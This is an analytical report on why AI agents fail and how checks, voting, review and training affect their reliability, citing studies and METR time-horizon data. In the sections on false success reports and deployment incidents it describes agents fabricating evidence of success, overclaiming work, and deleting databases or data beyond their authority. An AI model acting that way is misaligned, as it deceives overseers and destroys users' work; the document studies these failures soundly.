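METR's maintainer study allows a rough estimate of how much of the models' shortfall comes from changes that pass tests but that maintainers reject. On the adjusted scale, where human work scores 100%, the five models averaged about 57% when scored by tests and about 33% when scored by maintainers. Of the roughly 67-point shortfall under maintainer review, about 43 points came from failed tests and about 24, just over a third, came from changes that had passed. If a model passed nearly every test, almost all of any remaining shortfall would come from changes that passed but were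 rejected.

Much of that third may be consistent failure rather than unreliability, which means succeeding on one attempt and failing on the next. An agent that never updates the documentation fails consistently. Either it lacks the skill or nobody has told it that documentation matters to the project, and in the second case one line of instructions might fix the problem. An agent that updates the documentation on only some attempts is unreliable, and the same line may not be enough.

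The review studies can't fully separate these cases, because reviewers didn't examine repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. Epoch's tests have the same limitation, since each model had one attempt per task. The 2025 results do suggest that at least one fault was systematic rather than occasional, because 14 of the 15 changes lacked adequate tests of their own.

The maintainers' rejections fit the view that models improve most at what developers can score automatically. But code quality improved from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that models can get better at meeting the other requirements too. METR thought this might depend on whether language models can judge documentation, style and similar qualities well enough to supply the reward in training.

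The maintainers also rejected about 15 of the 47 human changes, although their own projects had already accepted every one. Reviewers disagree with each other, and a project's standards can change over time. The agents' acceptance rate of a little under 40% should therefore be compared with the 68% for human changes, not with 100%. Programmers can also normally revise a change after getting comments, which the agents could not do.

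This reply explains part of the agents' low scores, but not the difference between 40% and 68%, because the same maintainers judged both kinds of work without being told which was which. The comparison did favour people, because the human changes were finished versions that had already been reviewed. METR suggests a fairer test, measuring how long agents and people each take to produce a change ready to merge.

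In 2025, METR's reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair one of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes, counting both those that passed the tests and those that failed. A maintainer had needed about 78 minutes to do the whole task. Using the agent would therefore save time only if someone could read its change and find the faults in less than 36 minutes. METR had taken the tasks from an earlier trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them.

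## Whether models notice and repair their own mistakes

In METR's 2025 study, people had to repair the agent's work. An agent that found and fixed its own mistakes would save them that work and could complete much longer tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step and fixes a fraction r of its errors before they do lasting damage. Its chance of a lasting error at each step is then 0.01 × (1 − r), and only lasting errors compound.

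| Share of errors the agent fixes (r) | Lasting errors per step | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Fixing 90% of its errors helps an agent as much as making 90% fewer. An agent that gets one step in ten wrong could still manage long tasks if it fixed 99% of those errors, because it would then do as well as an agent that makes one error in 1,000 steps and never fixes any.

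Fixing a high share of errors is hard because the agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the cause, and make a change that works. If it manages each of these 80% of the time, it fixes only 51% of its errors, which roughly doubles the length of task it can complete. It may also damage correct work while trying to fix an error.

### Reviewing an answer without feedback

In early tests, models became less accurate when they reviewed their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked GPT-4 and other models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. This suggests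 that GPT-4 could correct some of its mistakes but couldn't reliably tell which answers were wrong.

The more accurate a model is, the more selective it has to be about changing its answers when it reviews them. Suppose a review fixes half of a model's wrong answers. If the model starts at 76% accuracy, the review raises accuracy as long as it spoils fewer than about 16% of the right answers. At 95.5%, the limit is 2.4%, because there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil.

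*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models overlook mistakes because the mistakes are in their own text. Tsui put the same mistake in either the user's message or the model's reply, then let the model continue. The 14 open models in the main test, none of which reasoned at length, were much more likely to reach the right answer when the mistake was in the user's message. The relative drop in accuracy when it was in the model's reply, which Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot, averaged 64.5%. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of mistakes in the user's message and 28% of the same mistakes in its own reply would have a blind spot of 65%.

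These models could correct the same mistakes when the user made them. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. Tsui traced the problem to training data. The typical example in ordinary training sets contains no words like "Wait" or "However" that signal a change of mind. In two large sets of reasoning models' output, the typical example contains 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and training a small Llama model on 5,306 short reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76%.

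The blind spot explains only some of the errors that models leave uncorrected. When Tsui presented models' own mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4 to 11% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. The blind spot may also depend on how researchers plant the mistake. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, found that even models without training in long reasoning often corrected errors inserted into their step-by-step reasoning.

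Research on self-correction without feedback is still divided, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a tool-use benchmark, ReflecTool-Bench, on which agents were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising errors from outside.

### Recovery during long runs

An agent has more chances to notice a mistake than a model answering a question, because its tools return results and error messages. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini and several open models. The tasks were software issues, command-line work and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and language models judged whether the agent had noticed it, based on the agent's later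 reasoning.

After a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. When they did notice, an error message had usually alerted them. They caught the mistake without such a signal in only about one run in seven.

The 30.5% can't be used as r in the earlier formula, because a run may contain several mistakes and the agent has to recover from all of them. An agent that made three mistakes in every run and had a 67% chance of repairing each would solve only 30% of the tasks.

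Mistakes also came in clusters. In software engineering, 3% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of steps that followed a wrong one. On the command line, the figures were 5% and 58%. Earlier mistakes cause some of the later ones, and self-conditioning may add more, but difficult tasks would produce clusters too.

A mistake can go unnoticed for a long time if it produces no error message. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. Its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed the command had worked. It built the whole site in the wrong folder and learned of the problem only at step 23, when another command reported that the folder was not a repository.

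Zhao and colleagues examined 1,794 runs by seven models from 2025 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Failed runs typically lasted 27 steps. In half of them, the model had made the decisive error by step 7. By about step 12, half had reached a point after which the annotators saw no recovery, though recovery may still have been possible. The first visible sign of trouble typically came later, around step 16.

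In 71% of the 610 successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. Some visible sign of an error appeared in about three quarters of both successful and failed runs, but successful agents acted on these signs far more often (92% against 37%). Part of that difference comes from the method, because Zhao and colleagues counted a failed agent's responses only up to the point where the run was beyond recovery, while a successful agent had the whole run to respond.

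Noticing more mistakes doesn't always lead to more repairs. In a study by Rahman and colleagues, agents on software tasks overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time. On command-line tasks, agents usually noticed their first mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a software project's tests can expose an error and confirm that a fix works. But command-line agents also see plenty of error messages. Their tasks may have been harder, or the messages less informative, since an error message can show that one command failed without showing whether the whole approach is wrong.

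### Acting on a diagnosis

An agent can also diagnose a mistake correctly and then fail to act on the diagnosis. *RIPPLE* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) tested this with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. Differently trained versions of the model continued the same 800 unfinished coding runs, which had gone wrong but could still be saved. A version trained only on whether the final code worked found the right cause in 67% of cases, took actions that matched a correct diagnosis in 59%, and made more tests pass than it broke in 53%.

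Xu and colleagues then trained a version with separate feedback on when it stopped to reflect, what it diagnosed, and what it did next. Its figures were 82%, 75% and 70%. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks, it solved 57.3%, compared with 50.8% for the original model. The gain on SWE-bench Verified was only 1.3 points and could have been due to chance. They found fewer recoverable mistakes on that benchmark, so the training had less to improve.

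Telling the original model to reflect at regular intervals worked less well than the special training. The original model raised false alarms in 71.5% of 400 error-free runs, compared with 8.9% for the trained version. On SWE-bench Pro, regular reflection turned 6.6% of tasks from failure to success and 4.8% from success to failure, while the figures for the special training were 8.8% and 2.3%. Huang and colleagues reported the same problem in 2023, when they found that a review helps only if it leaves correct work alone.

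Xu and colleagues found that a wrong diagnosis hurt recovery more than no diagnosis. The trained model's recovery rate fell from 63% to 40% when they removed its own diagnosis from its context, and to 26% when they substituted a plausible but mistaken one. Similarly, in 24% of the failed runs Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent detected that something was wrong but spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, typically for another 21 steps. Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after recovery had become impossible.

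Training can therefore raise r, within limits. The special training improved the success rate by 20 points on unfinished runs where there was enough evidence to diagnose the mistake and the damage could still be undone. Where neither was true, the gain was under two points.

### False reports of success

An agent that overlooks a failure will probably report success. Some agents also claim success when their own records contradict it. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent fabricated evidence of success, usually after the run was beyond recovery.

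In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured false claims in customer service simulations by comparing the agent's closing message with the database. The share of failures in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model is a reasoning model, but it tended to reason that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had. About 6% of all 9,876 conversations, including successful ones, ended in a clear false claim. In telephone support tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, only 3% of failures ended in such a claim. This suggests that checks discourage false claims, but no other setting let the customer check, and telephone support also differed from the other settings in other respects.

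Newer models also misreport how much work they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files that would fit in their context. A file counted as reviewed if the model had seen even one line found only in that file. The table shows how 100 runs ended for each of four models.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a full review |
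|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Across all 12 models, agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs, and 80% of those runs ended in a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The agents were capable of avoiding these errors, because opening a file is easy and they had a record of which files they had opened.

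The wording of a task may affect how often agents make false claims. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) reports that six models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses after a tool had failed. For the first three models tested, the rate was 85% when the prompt forced a choice between set answers and close to zero when the prompt was neutral. However, the prompts came with different tasks, so the wording may not fully explain the difference.

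Feedback can be misleading. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro that had to return an item to an online shop. The researchers had altered the site to send a false confirmation, and the agent declared the task finished without checking the order. On such altered tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 declared about 65% of runs complete, and 55% of those had failed. The tasks were designed to be difficult, so these rates would overestimate those in ordinary browsing.

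Records of real programming sessions give a better idea of everyday rates. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports that agents had written about their work and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. They also studied a separate set of cases in which an agent admitted, after a user challenged it, that a claim was wrong or unsupported. Some of those claims were minor, such as a miscounted list, but others concerned whether the work was finished. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded its changes to the wrong repository. Resolving these cases typically took three more messages from the user and five to six minutes of the agent's time.

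In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions and identified 16,118 problems that developers had objected to. Of these problems, 23% involved inaccurate reports by the agent, and that share grew between early 2025 and April 2026 even as problems became less frequent overall. The agent had corrected itself without being asked in only 3% of the problems that were visibly resolved. The study left out any mistake that an agent repaired before the developer complained, so the 3% figure doesn't measure the share of all errors that agents fix.

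### What deployment incidents say about rates

The most serious incidents happen when an agent continues after it should have stopped. Replit's assistant, for example, deleted a production database against its instructions. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping.

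Benchmark runs contain similar behaviour, and a passing score can hide it. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs. Three quarters were irreversible, and the agent acknowledged the risk in only 3% of cases. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

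Such cases show that agents can do serious damage despite clear instructions. They help developers find the causes, but estimating how often this happens would require knowing how many other runs went well. Dramatic failures are also more likely to be reported than runs in which the agent stopped to ask permission.

Only 11 of the 16,118 problems in Tang and colleagues' study involved damage that was hard to reverse, or about one for every 1,900 sessions. Most of the 11 involved an agent exceeding its explicit authority, for example by rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. The true rate could be higher, since the study missed damage that developers never mentioned to the agent. It could also differ for companies' private projects, because the study used logs that developers had made public.

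An operator's own record of runs without a disaster is weak evidence that an agent is reliable, unless the record is long. After 1,000 independent runs without a disaster, the operator can be 95% confident only that the disaster rate is below about 0.3%. At a rate just under that limit, the agent would cause about 30 disasters in its next 10,000 runs.

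## Whether outside checks can make an unreliable model dependable

A model that overlooks its own mistakes can still be part of a dependable system if something else catches them. Engineers have long built reliable machines from unreliable parts. Memory chips occasionally flip a bit, so many computers store extra bits with each block of data to find and reverse the change. On this view, reliability depends on the whole system, not just the model. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of research and practice, Jarmak (2026) argues that many failures people blame on the model start elsewhere, such as in the software that finds relevant files or in weak tests.

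Some protections work even when the model is wrong. Jarmak describes an incident in which the same failure could affect both a database and its recovery data. Separate permissions for the backups limit what an agent can delete, which a warning in the prompt doesn't do. Correcting wrong answers is harder and requires either repetition or a checker.

### Voting on every step

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used repetition to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and their system, MAKER, made all of them correctly. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length. MAKER works as follows:

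- Each call to the model asks for one move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the position it leads to.
- The software repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other.
- It throws away any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and the original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so

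probability that the right answer wins = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.99, the odds that a single vote is right are 99 to 1, and raising the required lead by one vote multiplies the odds that the winning answer is right by 99.

| Lead required (k) | Wrong decisions | Expected errors in 1,048,575 steps | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
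| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

A lead of four takes only about 4.1 calls per step on average. Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three (k = 3) because GPT-4.1 mini made errors in about one in 1,000 replies of normal length. At that error rate, a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance of a flawless run.

Voting works this well only if someone can split the task into short steps. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy themselves, and a Tower of Hanoi position contains everything the model needs to choose the next move. If each call had to produce several moves, the votes would agree less often, and the cost would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call. Finding a good way to split a task is still an open problem, although an early version of the system had some success splitting long multiplications by itself.

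The votes must also be comparable. Two correct programs rarely match word for word, so a simple count treats them as different answers. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five samples raised accuracy by only two percentage points on MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

The most demanding condition is that errors must not coincide. If the model is right only 40% of the time on a step and its wrong answers are all the same, voting until one answer leads by four lowers the chance of getting that step right to 16%. One such step could ruin a million-step run. When Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 random steps, it got no step wrong both times. But in the full run, one step took 18 rounds of voting. When the software kept long replies and repaired malformed ones, far more steps than expected had two wrong votes in a row. Discarding those replies removed some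 of these coinciding errors.

Voting may work less well on other puzzles. In Pushkin and Abbé's checkers experiment, repeated votes from GPT-5.2 could make the results worse on the few moves it usually got wrong.

### Voting among different models

Using several models might help, since they could fail on different problems. But voting can't select a right answer that none of the models gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, so a perfect method of choosing among their answers would score 94.8%. That 5.2% was only 17 problems, and some of those may have had wrong answer keys.

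Choosing the right answer is often harder than producing it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The best model scored 90.5%, but a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

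Instead of voting, a system can send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. On one mix of tests, Chen found that perfect routing among 15 models would have added 4.4 percentage points to the best model's 92.3%. Trained routers gained almost nothing over the best model, and GPT-5 mini, when asked to choose, sent every question to that model. The questions evidently contained few clues about which model would be right when the leading ones disagreed.

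Using better models may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, as did models from the same developer. Mixing models can still help if they are about equally good and fail on different questions. An operator can check both conditions on a sample of past tasks before paying for the extra calls.

### Generating and checking

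A system can also test each answer and try again if the answer fails. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed this for planning under the name LLM-Modulo. The model writes a plan, and programs called critics each check it for one kind of requirement. If they find any faults, the software sends the model a list of them and asks for another plan. They point out that the model still determines how often the system finds a plan that passes.

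*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested this loop on four scheduling tasks, with up to ten rounds. These are the results for GPT-4o.

| Task | One attempt | Up to ten rounds with critics |
|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries with budgets and preferences | 8% | 24% |
| Trips through several cities | 3% | 40% |
| Meeting as many friends as possible | 49% | 60% |
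| Finding a free slot in several calendars | 56% | 83% |

Even with critics, the system failed on three quarters of the travel itineraries. But when it ran out of rounds it returned no plan, so a user would not have mistaken a rejected plan for a good one. Gundawar and colleagues used the benchmarks' own checking code as critics, which an ordinary user would not have, but they found that GPT-4 Turbo could write critics that were equally good after small corrections.

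The critics that check a model's solutions have to be outside the model, or at least better at checking than it is. GPT-4 did worse on a graph-colouring puzzle when Kambhampati's group had it criticise its own solutions, as also happened with school mathematics.

Coding agents use the same loop when they run a project's tests, read the errors and revise the code. The difference is that tests are imperfect critics, which accept some wrong programs. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives how this limits the gain from more attempts. Suppose a model is right with probability p, and the checker accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. Then

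share of accepted answers that are right = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. The table shows a hard task on which the model is right 10% of the time, with a checker that accepts all right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The system submits the first answer that passes.

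| Attempts allowed | Submits a right answer | Submits a wrong answer | Submits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 5 | 34% | 31% | 35% |
| 20 | 52% | 47% | 1% |
| No limit | 53% | 47% | 0% |

With this checker, most of the operator's gain in completed work comes with a nearly equal increase in undetected failures, whereas a perfect checker would remove the wrong answers.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) asked how many attempts a model should make at a programming problem if a wrong program that passes the tests does harm. Easy problems usually pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. On a set of short programming problems, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even ignoring the compute used, and it was zero when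 the model was weak and errors were very harmful.

A better model produces fewer undetected failures, although each of its failures may be harder to detect. Iyengar found that the tests for those programming problems accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs, compared with 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, an early open model. But Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the tests were more likely to be wrong if a weaker model had written them. These findings are compatible because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, those acceptance rates imply that about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. An operator who upgrades the model should therefore measure again how often the checker accepts wrong answers.

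Many tasks have no tests, so developers often use other models as judges, but the judges' errors also coincide. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine judges was worth only about 2.2 independent ones. However, Iyengar found that taking the majority vote of nine judge calls instead of relying on one improved results on difficult science questions by up to 4.8 percentage points, though it made almost no difference in mathematics.

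A checker can also do harm by rejecting good work. Iyengar studied a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, with another model reviewing its changes. With one attempt per issue, the agent resolved 32.5% of issues without the reviewer and 25.1% with it. The reviewer helped only when the agent had more attempts. These scores count a rejected change as a failure, so an operator who prefers no change to a wrong one might still want the reviewer.

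### Teams of agents

Some developers use separate agents to plan, carry out and check a task. In theory, one agent can catch another's mistakes, but the agents also have to pass information to each other, which creates new ways to fail. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) collected more than 1,600 records from seven such systems and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result.

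Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams of agents with single agents that had the same tools and computing budget. In one kind of team, a coordinator assigned and checked the work, and in another, the agents discussed it as equals. The table shows average success rates on four of the six benchmarks.

| Task | Single agent | Team with a coordinator | Team of equals |
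|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

Financial analysis suits a team because agents can look into filings, news and other sources at the same time. Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps, each dependent on the last. A single agent could look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three turns. When the coordinator split such a job among three agents, two of them did unnecessary work, such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see.

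Teams whose agents worked separately, and whose results were combined without being compared, did worst on the Minecraft tasks, succeeding only 17% of the time. Kim and colleagues report that such teams amplified errors 17.2-fold, and that a coordinator reduced this to 4.4-fold. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not how many more tasks failed. The teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents.

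Teams of agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, every kind of team did slightly worse than one agent, though this test used only 20 issues. The models were from 2025 or earlier. If the threshold still holds, teams will help with fewer kinds of tasks as single agents improve.

When a multi-agent system recovers from an error, the agent that made the error often repairs it. *MASIF* (2026) traced how these systems absorbed errors during a run. In 20% of cases the agent corrected its own error, and in another 14% it worked around the error. Discussion between agents is a less dependable safeguard than a test. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which applies the mathematics of error-correcting codes to agents, leaves debate out of its main model because a debating agent can be persuasive and wrong.

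### What human review costs

A person who reads an agent's work is also a checker, whose time costs money and who misses some errors. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model the choice between doing a task by hand, delegating it, and delegating it with review. In a simplified version, an agent fails with probability q. Review takes R minutes and catches a share c of the failures, which the person then redoes by hand in H minutes. A missed error costs the equivalent of L minutes. If the person makes no mistakes and the agent's own cost is negligible, the average cost of a task is

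by hand: H

delegated without review: q × L

delegated with review: R + q × c × H + q × (1 − c) × L

Suppose the task takes an hour by hand, review takes 15 minutes and catches 80% of failures, and the agent fails 20% of the time.

| Cost of a missed error | By hand | Delegated without review | Delegated with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60 min | 12 min | 27 min |
| 5 hours | 60 min | 60 min | 37 min |
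| 20 hours | 60 min | 240 min | 73 min |

The same agent is worth using without review if its errors waste little time, with review if they waste a moderate amount, and not at all if they waste a great deal. The reviewer's skill matters as much as the agent's. In the last row, a reviewer who caught 95% of failures would cut the time for delegating with review from 73 minutes to 38, well below the time needed to do the task by hand.

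Setting the costs equal and solving for q gives the failure rate at which each choice stops paying.

| Cost of a missed error | Delegating with review beats working by hand if the agent fails less than | Skipping the review is cheapest if the agent fails less than |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 42% | 7.8% |
| 20 hours | 16% | 1.6% |
| 200 hours | 1.8% | 0.16% |

In this example, an agent that assists a person can therefore fail five to twelve times as often as one that works alone and still be worth using, because review reduces the loss from most failures to an hour of rework. Princeton University draws the same distinction in the summary of its reliability study, and calls a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures unacceptable for automation. That is right for work such as managing databases, where one error can set work back by weeks, but it is too strong as a general rule. In this example,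 an agent that failed 10% of the time would need no review if a missed error set work back by only an hour.

The person who decides whether to review may not be the one who bears the consequences of mistakes. Suppose an employer loses 20 hours to a missed error, but the employee loses only one. The employee saves time by skipping the review, at 12 minutes per task instead of 27, while the employer loses an average of four hours. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi show that access to AI can lower the value of some people's work in this way even when everyone acts rationally and the AI raises the basic success rate.

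Review also limits how much work agents can take over. In this example, checking the work and redoing failures takes a person about 25 minutes per task on average, so one person can handle about 20 tasks in an eight-hour day, however many the agents produce. Jarmak notes that large software organisations were already short of reviewers before agents began writing code.

Comparisons of speed and price often leave this out. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that leading models completed the tasks in *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of real professional work, about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than experts. It noted that these figures covered only the models' running time and fees. If each missed error adds five hours, the hour-long task above would still take 37 minutes on average with an agent that worked instantly and for free, a speedup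 of 1.6 times.

Automatic tests can reduce the reviewer's load by rejecting bad work first. But the errors that the tests miss may also be harder for a person to spot. An operator who adds tests should therefore measure again how many of the remaining errors reviewers catch, because a lower c could cancel part of the gain.

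## Whether reliability is catching up with capability

How much people will need to check agents' work depends on how quickly the agents' failure rates fall. METR's time horizons suggest these rates are falling fast, while Princeton's reliability scores suggest much slower progress.

### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on a new set of tasks. METR added open-ended tasks that a program can't score and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's headline horizons use a 50% success rate, so "finish" here means succeeding about half the time.

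The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is in line with earlier estimates for recent models and is not a new acceleration. METR's original trend, for models from 2019 to 2025, was a doubling every seven months, but growth was faster in the later years. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, and 89 days for models released since 2024.

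Models did worse on the tasks that required judgment. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and had its researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful. Even so, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A model can apparently clear that bar without designing a test that METR would use.

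Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had included a similar exercise in its September tests of Opus 5.5, using a collection of conceptual arguments that people had already rated.

METR noticed weak judgment in stronger models too. In June, METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model had solved, but occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. On an open-ended research task, it focused on poorly chosen measures of success. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

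### Comparing the 50% and 80% horizons

If reliability were catching up, the 80% horizon would grow faster than the 50% horizon and the ratio between them would approach 1. The table shows both horizons for five models. The first four rows use METR's original tasks, and the last uses the larger set from January 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon (confidence interval) | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
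| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28–94 min) | 15 min | 0.27 |
| o3 | 94 min (48–165 min) | 20 min | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min (44–144 min) | 20 min | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68–281 min) | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h (5.3–66 h) | just over 1 h | about 0.1 |

The 80% figures for o3, Opus 4 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which relayed METR's results. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR's tasks could hardly distinguish between models at that level.

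The ratios don't clearly show the 80% horizon falling behind the 50% horizon. The low ratio for Opus 4.6 suggests that it is, but that ratio comes largely from the model's few failures on very short tasks. When METR recalculated without them, the 50% horizon was 9 hours and the 80% horizon was a little over 2 hours, a ratio of nearly a quarter. On those figures, both horizons grew roughly eight- to tenfold in the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratios in the other rows differ too little to establish a trend, because the top of each 50% horizon's interval is three or four times the bottom.

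METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow them. That expectation depends partly on the choice of curve. If METR's logistic curve has the same slope for every model, as in the version that best predicted held-out results, the ratio between horizons at any two success rates is the same for every model. The data reasonably support a stable ratio between 50% and 80%, but they provide little evidence about 99%, where a small error rate on tasks of every length could stop the horizon from growing.

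### Why the gap can stay open while tasks become reliable

If both horizons double at the same pace, their ratio stays the same forever, but the 80% horizon still reaches any given length after a fixed delay:

delay = doubling time × log₂(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

Suppose the 50% horizon is 40 hours, the 80% horizon is a tenth of that, and both double every 3.6 months. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon will reach 40 hours in 12 months. The last column of this table uses METR's logistic curve with a slope of about 0.6, which gives the tenfold ratio between the two horizons.

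| Time | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 hours | 4 hours | 50% |
| After 1 year | 400 hours | 40 hours | 80% |
| After 2 years | 4,000 hours | 400 hours | 94% |
| After 3 years | 40,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 98.5% |

The horizons in the last row are extrapolations far beyond any test, since 40,000 hours is about 20 years of full-time work. But the calculation shows how models can seem permanently unreliable while improving quickly. Failures on the same 40-hour task drop from one in two to about one in 70 as new models arrive, but someone who always gives the newest model the longest task it has an even chance of completing sees it fail half the time every year.

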